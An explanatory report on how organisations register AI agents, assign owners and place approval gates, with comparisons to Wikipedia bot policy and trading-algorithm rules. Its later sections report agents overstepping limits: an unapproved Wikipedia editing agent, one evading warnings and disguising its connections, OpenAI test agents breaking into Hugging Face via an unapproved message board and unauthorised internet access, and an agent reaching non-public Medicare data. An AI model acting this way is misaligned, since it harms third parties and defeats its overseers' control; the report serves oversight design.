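# Agent registries and owner assignment for approval gates on AI agents

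## Agents, approval gates, registries and owners

An agent registry is an organisation's list of the AI agents it has approved for use. Each entry gives the agent's identity, its limits and its owner, the person or team answerable for it. Organisations keep registries partly because they want to decide whether an agent may go into use or do something risky, and they can only hold back agents they know about. An approval gate is the point where an agent or its action waits until a person or a rule allows it.

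An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps and act through tools with some independence. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies, says that no definition is generally agreed on. Descriptions of an agent's parts differ much less than definitions do.

### How an agent acts

The model takes in text and produces text. Instructions in ordinary language set its role and what it should avoid. Tools are the functions the agent uses to act on anything outside itself, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. Credentials are the keys or tokens that show other systems which account a request comes from, and therefore what that request is allowed to do. Many agents also have a memory of earlier work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption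 of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, adds triggers, which are conditions that start an agent automatically.

Take an invented firm, an online seller of household goods, with an agent that issues customer refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the message triggers the agent. The software around the model feeds it the message and the agent's instructions. The model's output is a request to look up the order. The software runs the search with the agent's credentials and feeds the result back. The model's next output is a request to refund $40, and the payment system checks the credentials and pays. Microsoft calls the part that runs this cycle the orchestration layer; it repeats until the agent reaches its goal or a stopping point. Refunds of up to $200 go through automatically. Anything larger waits for a member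 of the refunds team. (The firm, the agent and all their figures are invented.)

The model in this example only produces a request. Its tools and credentials determine whether that request moves any money. IMDA therefore distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own steps. The refund agent has a small action-space of two tools. A computer-use agent, which works through a browser and the rest of a computer, can do anything a person could do at the same screen.

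### How one firm comes to run hundreds

Few firms plan to run hundreds of agents. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum describes three ways they accumulate. Developers build side projects that come to do real business work, often with wide access because the developers have it themselves. Departments independently set up agents and connect them to outside services. Software suppliers add agents to products the firm already pays for, and many of these are on by default. Baum runs Roval, a company that sells tools for governing agents, so he has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. But the routes he describes also appear in the documentation of companies that make or use agents.

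People no longer need to be programmers to build an agent. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a low-code tool, lets users assemble one with little or no programming, and Microsoft describes staff using it to create agents quickly. Agents also come inside purchased software. Baum says a single product may contain three, five or ten AI features that each behave as a separate agent. Alex Simons, a Microsoft vice-president, has written about work to give a separate identity to every agent created in ServiceNow or Workday, two widely used business applications. In a case study in the May 2026 edition of the Singapore framework, IMDA reports that the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, treats suppliers' agents as a separate risk. By default, MSD confines these agents to the product they came with, because their behaviour across several platforms may not have been fully tested.

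The same edition reports that Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its functions, from marketing to software engineering. In *Oracle AI World*, Goldstuck quotes an Oracle executive, TK Anand, as saying that a company with agents in every part of its business would have hundreds of thousands. Anand was launching a product for managing them, so his number is best read as a seller's forecast. IMDA calls the underlying problem agent sprawl, meaning that agents multiply and nobody manages them centrally.

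Any figure for the number of agents depends on what counts as one agent. Some agents create sub-agents to handle part of a task, and Microsoft notes that an automated workflow might create and destroy an agent thousands of times a day. The invented firm counts an agent once, no matter how many copies are running.

### Deployment gates and action gates

An agent passes a deployment gate once, before it or a new version of it goes into use. Microsoft's administration console for its office software has one. An employee submits an agent, and an administrator either publishes it to the organisation's internal store or rejects it. MSD varies the depth of this review across five levels of agency. The lowest goes through a light process, the middle ones through an impact assessment and the highest through an architecture review, with testing where appropriate.

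An action gate applies every time a running agent attempts an action of a listed kind. Each time the refund agent prepares a refund of $350, the payment is held while a member of the refunds team looks at the order and the customer's complaint and then approves or refuses the refund.

A reviewer at the deployment gate can examine the agent's design, permissions and test results but has no specific refund to judge, while the person approving a refund can see the case but probably knows little about the agent's design. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a hypothetical example of the danger of relying on the deployment gate alone. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges,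 and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. A check at the time of payment would at least have given someone a chance to notice.

Action gates use up attention, though. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well so far. A firm that asks for approval of everything will soon have people who click "approve" on everything. So firms have to choose. Dayos, an automation company in the IMDA case studies, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic:

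- Password resets, access requests and similar jobs, 60% of the total, run without an engineer. The person who made the request confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a sample every other week or so.
- For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between business systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, and a qualified engineer has to sign off before anything happens.
- The agent does not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes and releases of new software into live use.

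Some approvals last longer than a single action. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, a user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command on the computer can become permanent for a project. Permanent permission makes the action gate much more like a deployment gate for that command. Tencent partly compensates by requiring new approval when a previously allowed command looks suspicious.

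### Four levels of human involvement

The January 2026 edition of the Singapore framework defines four levels for how often an agent has to stop and ask. The framework is advice to companies, and the government's launch notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance on deploying agents responsibly. The last column of the table applies each level to the invented refund agent.

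| Level | What the person does | When the agent needs approval | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Directs and approves every step | At every step | Asks before looking up the order, and again before paying |
| Agent and human collaborate | Works alongside the agent and can pause it or take over at any time | At significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment | Looks up orders freely, asks before every refund |
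| Agent operates, human approves | Decides the critical cases | Only when something fails or the step is critical, for example a payment over a set limit or the deletion of a database | Asks only before refunds above $200 |
| Agent operates, human observes | May audit the work afterwards | Never | Pays every refund; staff may check the records later |

Approval is therefore required at every level except "agent operates, human observes". The refund agent, as the firm actually runs it, belongs under "agent operates, human approves", where IMDA's examples include a payment above a predefined amount.

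IMDA reworded "agent proposes, human operates" in May. Under the January text, the human directed and approved each step. Now the human "reviews and approves every agent action", so the agent can choose what to do next as long as a person approves it first.

One agent can work at several levels at once. CodeBuddy, for example, reads files without asking but by default needs permission to change them. It therefore makes more sense to assign levels to kinds of action than to whole agents. For an agent that never has to ask, the deployment gate is the only approval that can come before any harm. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so a firm with hundreds of agents will probably let many of them run with few approvals or none.

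### Inventories, registries, identities and owners

An organisation's fleet is all the agents running in or for it, known or not. An inventory lists every agent that someone has found, approved or not. A registry lists the agents that the organisation has approved for use.

The invented firm has 210 agents in its registry. A search finds those 210 and 30 more that nobody admitted, so its inventory has 240 entries. The firm estimates that it actually has 300 agents, which would leave another 60 running where nobody has looked.

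Suppliers use the word "registry" loosely. Oracle's AI Registry, as Goldstuck describes it, is a central inventory that records each agent's ownership, version, permissions and status. The Australian Signals Directorate uses "trusted registry" more strictly, and says systems should deny access to any agent or key missing from it. If a firm uses its inventory as a trusted registry in this sense, it approves every agent in it merely because the agent was found.

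An agent identity is an account or key belonging to one agent that lets systems distinguish it from people and other agents. Microsoft argues that older kinds of account fit agents badly. A human account is designed for someone who types a password. An ordinary application's account is designed for long-lived software with a known owner, while an agent may exist for only a few minutes. If the refund agent used the refunds manager's login, the payment log would attribute the agent's refunds to her, and nobody could cut off the agent's access without cutting off hers.

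Every agent built in Copilot Studio automatically gets an identity, and Microsoft's system records the builder as its sponsor, Microsoft's term for the person or group accountable for an agent. An agent can have both without anyone but the builder having looked at it, so having an identity doesn't mean an agent has been admitted.

The owner is the person or team answerable for the agent. IMDA recommends linking each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, though somebody still has to answer for a supervising agent. Products also split the role. In Microsoft's scheme, an "owner" is usually a technical administrator and is optional, but each agent identity must have at least one "sponsor". There is also a "manager", who is responsible for the agent within the organisation's hierarchy. In the invented firm, the manager of the refunds team owns the refund agent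 and answers for its limits and for whether it should be running, while her staff approve individual refunds.

### Shadow agents and orphaned agents

A shadow agent is a running agent that is not in the registry. Usually nobody needs to have hidden it. An office worker might build an agent to sort invoices and never think to report it, or a supplier's update might switch on a new feature. In the invented firm, the shadow agents are the 30 that the search found outside the registry and the estimated 60 that it missed.

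An orphaned agent is a running agent whose recorded owner has left, moved or no longer answers for it. Baum describes developers who change jobs or roles and forget to turn their agents off. Microsoft's August 2025 customer notice, *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025), defines ownerless agents as those whose creators have left the organisation. If the refunds manager resigns and nobody takes over her entry, the refund agent becomes an orphan that day, but it keeps issuing refunds and its registry entry still looks complete.

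A shadow agent is missing from the registry, though its maker may be easy to reach and able to switch it off quickly. An orphaned agent is registered but has no current owner. A shadow agent can bypass an approval gate that covers only registered agents, while an orphaned agent's approval request may go to someone who has left the organization. Someone has to find a shadow agent before registering it or shutting it down, whereas an orphaned agent needs a new owner or retirement. Microsoft lists separate administrator tasks in its console for agents awaiting approval and agents without owners.

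An agent can have both problems, as when a developer builds one as a side project, never registers it, and then leaves. Strictly, it is a shadow agent, because no owner was ever recorded. Adding it to the registry under the developer's name would only make it an orphan.

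## Why an approval gate needs a list of agents and a person to ask

When a hypothetical firm's refund agent tries to pay a customer $350, a member of the refunds team must approve or reject the payment. A sound decision depends on which agent is asking, what the firm approved it to do, who may approve the payment, and who can stop the agent if the approval turns out to be wrong. The request contains only an account name, an order number and an amount, so it provides little of this information.

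The table shows what goes missing when the firm has no registry, and when it has one but the agent's owner has left.

| What the decision depends on | No registry | A registry entry, but no working owner |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is asking | An account name, which may belong to a person or to an agent nobody approved | Still available |
| What the firm approved it to do | Missing, so the reviewer can only judge whether the request looks reasonable | Recorded, but nobody updates it when the agent's job changes |
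| Who may say yes | Only the team that guards that kind of action, if there is one | The same team for routine actions; unusual requests go to someone who has left |
| Who can stop the agent | Someone has to find out who built it | An administrator can cut off its account, perhaps without knowing what depends on it |

An agent identity shows only that two requests came from the same agent. For the gate to check whether the firm decided to admit that agent, someone must have recorded the decision where the gate can look it up.

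Some approval rules don't depend on who owns the agent. A rule such as "the refunds team approves refunds above $200" depends on the payment, so it works for any caller. But this kind of rule doesn't cover actions that have no obvious team to approve them. Suppose an agent asks to delete 4,000 old customer records. The database administrator can tell whether the deletion is technically safe, but probably not whether the business wants it. The agent's owner should be able to answer that.

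A missing owner matters most when someone has to stop the agent. A clerk who refuses one refund does not stop the agent from preparing the next, and may have no power to switch it off. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that control exists only where someone can notice that something is badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what was done. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. The paper is mainly about the laboratories that build the most capable models, but it asks the same questions of any company that uses such systems. It calls for a named person, not a committee or a job title, which is stricter than IMDA's advice that a department will do. It also calls an authority to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and asks for evidence that the stop works.

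### How much a gate can stop

Coverage is the share of the fleet's risky actions that pass through an approval gate. Call it r. Of the bad actions that reach the gate, reviewers catch a share c. If bad actions are equally common inside and outside the gate's reach, then

share of bad actions stopped = r × c

For example, if r = 0.7 and c = 0.9, then 700 of 1,000 bad actions reach a reviewer, who stops 630 and misses 70 (all figures are invented). The other 300 go ahead without review, so the gate stops 630 of the 1,000, or 63%.

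The firm would gain more by raising r than by improving its reviewers. Raising r to 0.95 with the same reviewers would bring the total to 86%. Raising c to 0.99, which would take extraordinary reviewers, would bring it to 69%, and even perfect reviewers could not bring it above 70%, because the total cannot exceed r.

The invented firm has registered 210 of an estimated 300 agents, or 70%. That share equals r, the firm's coverage, only if every agent attempts the same number of risky actions and the gate catches all of those by registered agents and none by the others. One agent that makes payments may matter more than fifty that summarise meetings. Under the same assumptions, registering the 30 extra agents found in the search would raise r to 0.8 and the share stopped to 72%. The firm would need to register 285 of the 300 agents for r to reach 0.95.

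Raising coverage r from 0.7 to 0.95 sends reviewers about 36% more requests, and tired reviewers catch less. But with r at 0.95, their catch rate c could fall from 0.9 to about 0.66 and the gate would still stop about as much as it did with r at 0.7.

The assumption that bad actions are equally common everywhere is the weak point. Nobody has tested a shadow agent or set its limits, and it may run with all the access its maker has. That would make bad actions commoner outside the gate. On the other hand, many shadow agents do small office jobs, and the firm may have registered its riskiest agents first. If bad actions are k times as common among the risky actions that bypass the gate, the formula becomes

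share stopped = c × r / (r + k(1 − r))

With k = 1 this reduces to r × c.

| Coverage r | Catch rate c | Stopped if bad actions are equally common (k = 1) | Stopped if they are twice as common outside the gate (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 63% | 48% |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 69% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% | 81% |

When k is 2, better reviewers add 5 percentage points and better coverage adds 33. If bad actions are only half as common outside the gate as inside it, the starting figure is 74% instead of 63%, and finding the missing agents is less urgent. A firm can't know its own k until it has found some shadow agents and looked at what they do. The formula also gives every bad action the same weight, so a mistaken $10 refund counts as much as a deleted database.

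### A gate at the payment system

The gate described so far works by recognising agents, but it can instead sit at the resource, meaning the system the agent acts on. If the payment system is the enforcement point, the place that can refuse a request, it holds every refund above $200, whether the request comes from the refund agent, a shadow agent or a member of staff. Coverage of those refunds is 100%, and no list of agents is needed.

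NHI Management Group, which sells training on the accounts and keys used by software, made a related case in June 2026, drawing on a post by the company Scramble ID. It argued that an inventory built from periodic searches is always out of date, because staff adopt agents first and report them later, if ever. They do this by granting an app access to their mail or switching on a feature in a product they already have. The group would give every approved agent its own identity and have it sign each request cryptographically, so that systems refuse any request without a valid signature. It considers an inventory somewhat useful for reducing exposure but too slow to be the main defence.

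Existing registry entries also go out of date. NHI Management Group's *What breaks when agent ownership is treated as a one-time registration step?* describes the most common difficult case as an agent that still has its rightful owner, but whose role has expanded through a changed prompt, a new connection or a sub-agent. The agent's record "may be accurate and still obsolete from a risk perspective".

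This is a good argument for putting gates at resources, and the payment gate is probably the first one to build. It is a weaker argument against keeping a registry. Suppose someone builds a shadow agent to sort invoices, and it starts issuing $150 refunds through that person's login. Each refund is below the limit, so the payment system pays it. The account name, order number and amount don't show that the firm never approved this agent to handle refunds. The firm could restrict the payment system to a short list of permitted callers, but that list would be a registry for one system.

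Signatures also depend on a registry. A signature proves which agent sent a request, but a system can turn away unapproved agents only if somebody has recorded which identities are approved. NHI Management Group's advice to security teams starts with mapping every agent-like actor to an owner and a way to revoke its access. The group objects to an inventory compiled in a search and then left alone, but its proposals already include a registry that systems consult at each request.

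A reviewer also can't find out from the resource whom to ask about a request. A clerk can check the order behind a refund, but a database administrator may have to review a deletion requested by an account that nobody recognises. Refusing is usually safe, although the deletion may be part of a legitimate job that another department relies on.

A refusal doesn't stop the agent. It can try again, split the job into pieces that fall under the limit, or use a system that has no gate. The last is a serious risk because a firm has to build a gate into each resource separately and may be unable to add one to a supplier's product. Until somebody finds the agent and switches it off, each system has to handle its requests separately.

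Using the approval gate and the registry together should also help keep the registry up to date. If the payment system refuses callers that are missing from the registry, an unlisted agent's job fails and its maker has a reason to register it. People have much less reason to correct a list that no system depends on.

### Wikipedia's approved bots

Wikipedia's volunteers have to oversee software that other people build and run. English Wikipedia's bot policy covers programs that edit the encyclopedia automatically. Its stated reasons for controlling them are that they can edit far faster than people, that each edit gets less scrutiny, and that a faulty bot can cause severe disruption.

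Someone who wants to run a bot files a request that states precisely what the bot will do. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a body of technically experienced volunteers, typically allows a short monitored trial. Other editors comment, and the group approves or declines the request. Approval covers a specific task rather than the bot in general. For example, if a bot archives old discussions for one project, its operator can change how old a discussion must be without asking again, but should probably file a new request before archiving another project's page.

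Each bot edits from its own account. The account's name must make clear that it is automated, and its user page must prominently identify the operator's account. The operator is responsible for the bot's edits and for repairing any damage. Operators must also answer other editors' questions promptly, or make sure somebody else does, as a condition of running a bot. Many bots have a stop button on their user page. Any administrator may block an account that performs automated tasks without approval.

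An editor who sees a bad bot edit can usually use the bot's account to find its approved task, its operator and a way to stop it. Only an administrator may run a bot with administrator powers, and if the operator loses those powers, the bot should lose them immediately, except after an uncontroversial resignation.

Ordinary bots have a looser rule. A bot loses its approval, after a week's notice, once both it and its operator have been inactive for two years. A bot that keeps editing after its operator has disappeared therefore stays approved until someone complains and an administrator steps in.

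Wikipedia editors had to apply the policy to an AI agent in March 2026. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian, reports that an agent of that name wrote several articles without approval. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the prose as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March, and an editor then blocked the account. Gizmodo quotes a blog post that the agent later published, in which the block is described as fair because nobody had filed for approval. According to the post, someone had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but the agent chose the articles and made the changes without human approval.

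The approval rule gave editors a clear reason to block the account, but only after volunteers who could recognize machine-written prose had noticed it. The agent edited at a human pace, and according to The Wikipedian, nothing in the existing framework was designed to catch that. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, which had ignored warnings and disguised where its connections came from. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* describes a newer guideline that limits how editors may use language models to write. The guideline may make undeclared agents easier to remove, but someone still has to spot them.

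Editors also had no reliable way to reach the operator. The only name they had came from the agent's own posts, and The Wikipedian got no reply from the person believed to be responsible. One editor halted the agent with a string of text that triggers a safety feature in Claude, the model it ran on. The string failed when another editor tried it days later, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code in between. Blocking the account ended the edits to articles, but the agent kept posting on a blog and a social network.

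Most people can edit most of Wikipedia without asking anyone, so Wikipedia doesn't check ordinary edits against its register before they go through. A firm that controls its own payment system can add such a check before a payment goes through.

### Trading algorithms

Trading firms face a problem closer to that of a company with its own fleet of agents. In algorithmic trading, a program decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and major investment firms, reviewed how firms governed this trading between November 2014 and March 2017. It found that some firms' governance frameworks did not cover all their algorithmic trading, according to the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2018). The PRA's *Algorithmic trading* (2018) cites that review as the basis for new expectations,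 which took effect on 30 June 2018.

The PRA (2018) published these as supervisory statement SS5/18. Before a firm approves an algorithm, the algorithm must have owners who are accountable for its use and performance. It must also have passed its tests, and every relevant department must have signed off on the risks that concern it. The firm keeps "a single and comprehensive inventory of algorithms". Each entry contains:

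- a unique identifier, a short description and a link to the documentation
- the owner or owners
- the algorithm's status, such as in use, in development or recently retired
- the dates of approval and, where it applies, retirement
- the scope of the approval by region, asset class, instrument, desk and portfolio, along with any restrictions

Staff who did not develop the algorithms review this inventory at least once a year, and the PRA can ask to see it. A regional variant counts as a new algorithm and needs its own testing and approval. The firm also keeps an inventory of its risk controls, which shows who receives each alert and who may change each setting.

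Under SS5/18, someone has to own the kill switch as a separate responsibility. The kill switch is the set of controls that halt trading or cut off a user's access. Trading can be restarted only manually, and the procedure has to identify who has the authority to restart it. The firm periodically checks that the kill switch works and how fast it acts.

The EU rules come from the European Commission's *General organisational requirements* (2016), known as RTS 6. They have applied since January 2018, and the UK has kept a version of them. A firm would find it hard to comply with RTS 6 without an inventory, though the regulation doesn't explicitly require one. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to do that it must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The European Securities and Markets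 Authority (ESMA, 2017) calls this ability essential in its guidance, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected.

RTS 6 also requires that people be reachable. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Firms must periodically test their contact procedures, including outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

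The same regulation requires a gate at the resource. Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages apply before an order reaches the market, whichever algorithm produced it. Orders from clients who trade through a firm's connection always pass through the firm's own controls, whatever checks the clients have made. This is close to what critics of inventories recommend, and it still depends on named people. If the firm wants to send an order that the controls have blocked, the risk function must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it, for that trade only. After a strategy has been repeated a set number of times, the system shuts down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

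The evidence on how well this works comes from regulators' reviews of firms. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, reported in *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) that some firms had no suitable process for identifying algorithmic trading across their business. It called identification "a fundamental step" and acknowledged that it could be hard for larger firms. Weaker firms had used a broad definition and a basic search, which found the algorithms in well-established areas but often missed areas that used them less. Others could describe their algorithms only in generic terms.

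Firms were doing better seven years later. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade on their own account. Most kept complete inventories, though some left out who was approved to operate each algorithm. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many blocked orders that broke a limit from leaving the firm's internal gateway. But some firms had not defined or documented who owned those controls. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator used attestations, which are formal assurances about progress, with two firms.

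The FCA says that firms' self-assessments had improved since 2018. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the rules, because the earlier review also covered investment banks and investment managers, while the 2025 sample was small and included only one type of firm. Neither review measured whether firms with better inventories sent fewer bad orders.

The 2025 results give some support to placing gates at the resource. All ten firms had adequate controls on their orders, while several had gaps in their lists or in their records of who was responsible. But trading suits such gates, because orders leave a firm through a limited number of market connections and have prices and quantities that software can check. An ordinary company's agents send emails, edit files and work inside suppliers' products, and it is much harder to write a numerical limit for a misleading email.

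Even in trading, regulators are still working on the subject. ESMA (2026) issued a supervisory briefing in February because national authorities had diverged in how they supervised controls on orders, governance, testing and outsourcing. According to the law firm Linklaters, the guidance on controls draws on a supervisory exercise that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, highlights the risk that firms may not realise they are using algorithms embedded in an outside provider's system. The trading firm remains solely responsible for compliance, even for algorithms it did not know it was using.

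## What happens when an unregistered agent acts

An employee in the invented firm's accounts department files several hundred supplier invoices a month. In January she connects an AI agent to her mailbox and to the accounts system and lets it do the filing. The agent uses her login, because that is the only one she has to give it. She doesn't report it, because nobody has asked her to. (The employee, the agent and all the dates and amounts in this example are invented.)

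Just after 2 a.m. on 3 March, the agent reads a scanned invoice from a packaging supplier, takes a bank account number from the wrong page and saves it in the supplier's record. The next payment run, on 10 March, sends $18,400 to another company. On 7 April the supplier asks why nobody has paid it.

### From the wrong entry to the right person

When a registered agent tries to change a supplier's bank details, the firm's action gate holds the change until someone in finance approves it. But the gate recognises agents by their identities, and the unregistered agent signs in as a clerk who may edit supplier records. Its change goes straight through, and nobody receives an approval request.

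The accounts system logs the agent's edit to the supplier record under the clerk's name and raises an alert, because the edit happened outside office hours. If the agent were registered, the alert would go to the owner listed in the registry. This agent has no entry, so the alert goes to the security team's shared queue. Nobody opens it, since a clerk editing a supplier record is probably the least alarming item there that week.

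On 8 April the finance manager finds the log entry and asks the clerk about it. She truthfully says she was asleep. The security team reasonably but wrongly suspects a stolen password and locks her account. This stops the agent, which nobody yet knows exists, but it also stops the clerk from working. Two days later someone reviews the apps connected to her mailbox and asks what one of them is for. The team now has to check every record changed from her account since January, because the log doesn't distinguish her edits from the agent's.

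The firm noticed the error after 35 days, stopped the agent after 36 and learned that an agent was involved after 38. It could stop the agent before identifying it only because the agent depended on an account the firm controlled.

This case was fairly easy because the log named the person who had set up the agent. Responders have less information with other kinds of access.

| How the agent gets its access | What the firm's log shows | Whom responders have to find | What stops the agent |
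|---|---|---|---|
| An account that a whole team shares | The team's account | Whichever member connected an agent to it | A new password, which also locks out the team |
| An employee's personal account with an outside AI service | Perhaps only that the employee forwarded or downloaded some files | The employee, who may be the only one able to see what the agent did | The employee or the outside service |
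| A feature inside purchased software | The product's own account, or the last employee to use it | The product's administrator, and possibly the supplier | A setting, if the supplier provides one |

A gate at the resource, such as a rule requiring a second employee to confirm every change of bank details, would have caught the error, but the firm still would not have known that an agent was working at night with a clerk's access.

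### A 98% review rate

Meanwhile, the firm's figures look excellent. Suppose its agents attempt 1,000 risky actions in a month, and 700 reach the gate. Staff review 686. The other 14 time out before anyone looks at them and go ahead, because the firm has set this gate to fail open, meaning that an action proceeds when no decision arrives. The monthly report gives a review rate of 686 out of 700, or 98%.

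The remaining 300 actions never reached the gate, so they don't appear in the firm's report. If the firm counted them, the review rate would be 686 out of 1,000, or about 69%, and the number of unreviewed actions would be 314 instead of 14.

| What the firm reports | Among the agents and actions it knows of | In the whole estimated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions reviewed | 686 of 700 (98%) | 686 of 1,000 (69%) |
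| Agents with a recorded owner | 210 of 210 (100%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Wrong changes to supplier records by agents, March | 0 | At least 1 |

The zero in the last row is the most misleading figure, because the firm first recorded the wrong bank details as a clerk's mistake. Incident counts that depend on agent identities miss the incidents that unregistered agents cause, which makes those agents look harmless.

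A manager who sees 98% will naturally try to reach 100%. Reviewing the last 14 actions would raise the true rate from 68.6% to 70%. Suppose the firm instead registers the 30 extra agents it found in its search, so that 800 actions reach the gate. The reviewers fall behind and review only 95% of them. The rate in the monthly report falls from 98% to 95%, but the true rate rises to 76%. If the firm judges its managers by the reported rate, it gives them a reason not to look for more agents.

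The firm can instead report "686 reviewed, of an estimated 1,000." This is less comfortable, but readers can see that the 1,000 is a guess.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the two best-documented recent cases of agents acting without permission, OpenAI had deliberately started the agents for its own training and testing. They were not shadow agents that an employee had set up, and they had technical abilities that an invoice agent is unlikely to have. The cases still show how long it can take to trace an agent's actions to somebody responsible, and then to tell the people affected.

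In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, and times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to unusual network activity by agents in a test. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
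| 5 July | Another alert leads responders to find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal software store. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
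| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 points to agents in the same kind of test. Responders begin stopping the test runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly. |

On 17 July, the company whose agents had carried out the attack was asking the victim about it as a worried customer, and neither side knew that the company's own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which its staff used, with the help of AI, to reconstruct the attack in hours. They could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it ran on. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, replaced credentials and rebuilt machines, but it had no way to switch off the agents.

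OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually connected their investigations through credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the agents a week after the attack ended.

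Luck helped make the connection, because the 19 July alert concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems that OpenAI says was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, the connection might have depended on Hugging Face recognising the server name and asking about it.

The 27 June alert is more troubling because it did reach someone. Responders found the run causing the activity, and on-call staff decided to let it continue. Stopping it would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from later runs, but it might have made people look harder before the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Around 26 May, for example, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have.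 In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or appreciate why messages between agents mattered.

Stopping everything took longer than identifying it. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. They then found another version they had apparently missed, which had been handling little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

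Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the unapproved message board between 7 and 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at that week, which excludes the decision of 27 June and the tracing on 19 and 20 July. Readers must mostly rely on OpenAI's account of those events, though the company says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike,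 to validate key findings.

The most severe alerts from OpenAI's new monitoring system now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack, though it is assessing its own system. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the earlier warning, because staff investigated the run on 27 June and let it continue. Under the new rule, they would need to establish that the alert was false before doing so.

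Hugging Face made a similar change after the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend. A serious alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests after the Hugging Face attack and in August found another incident. In June it had asked an experimental agent to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of this almost three months later.

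Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally. |
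| 10 September, 2:42am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September, 2:12pm | Services Australia's staff see the email during a daily check. |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate. They take the portal offline at 6pm. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. |

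Some accounts date the access to 18 June, which was still the date in California. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from then.

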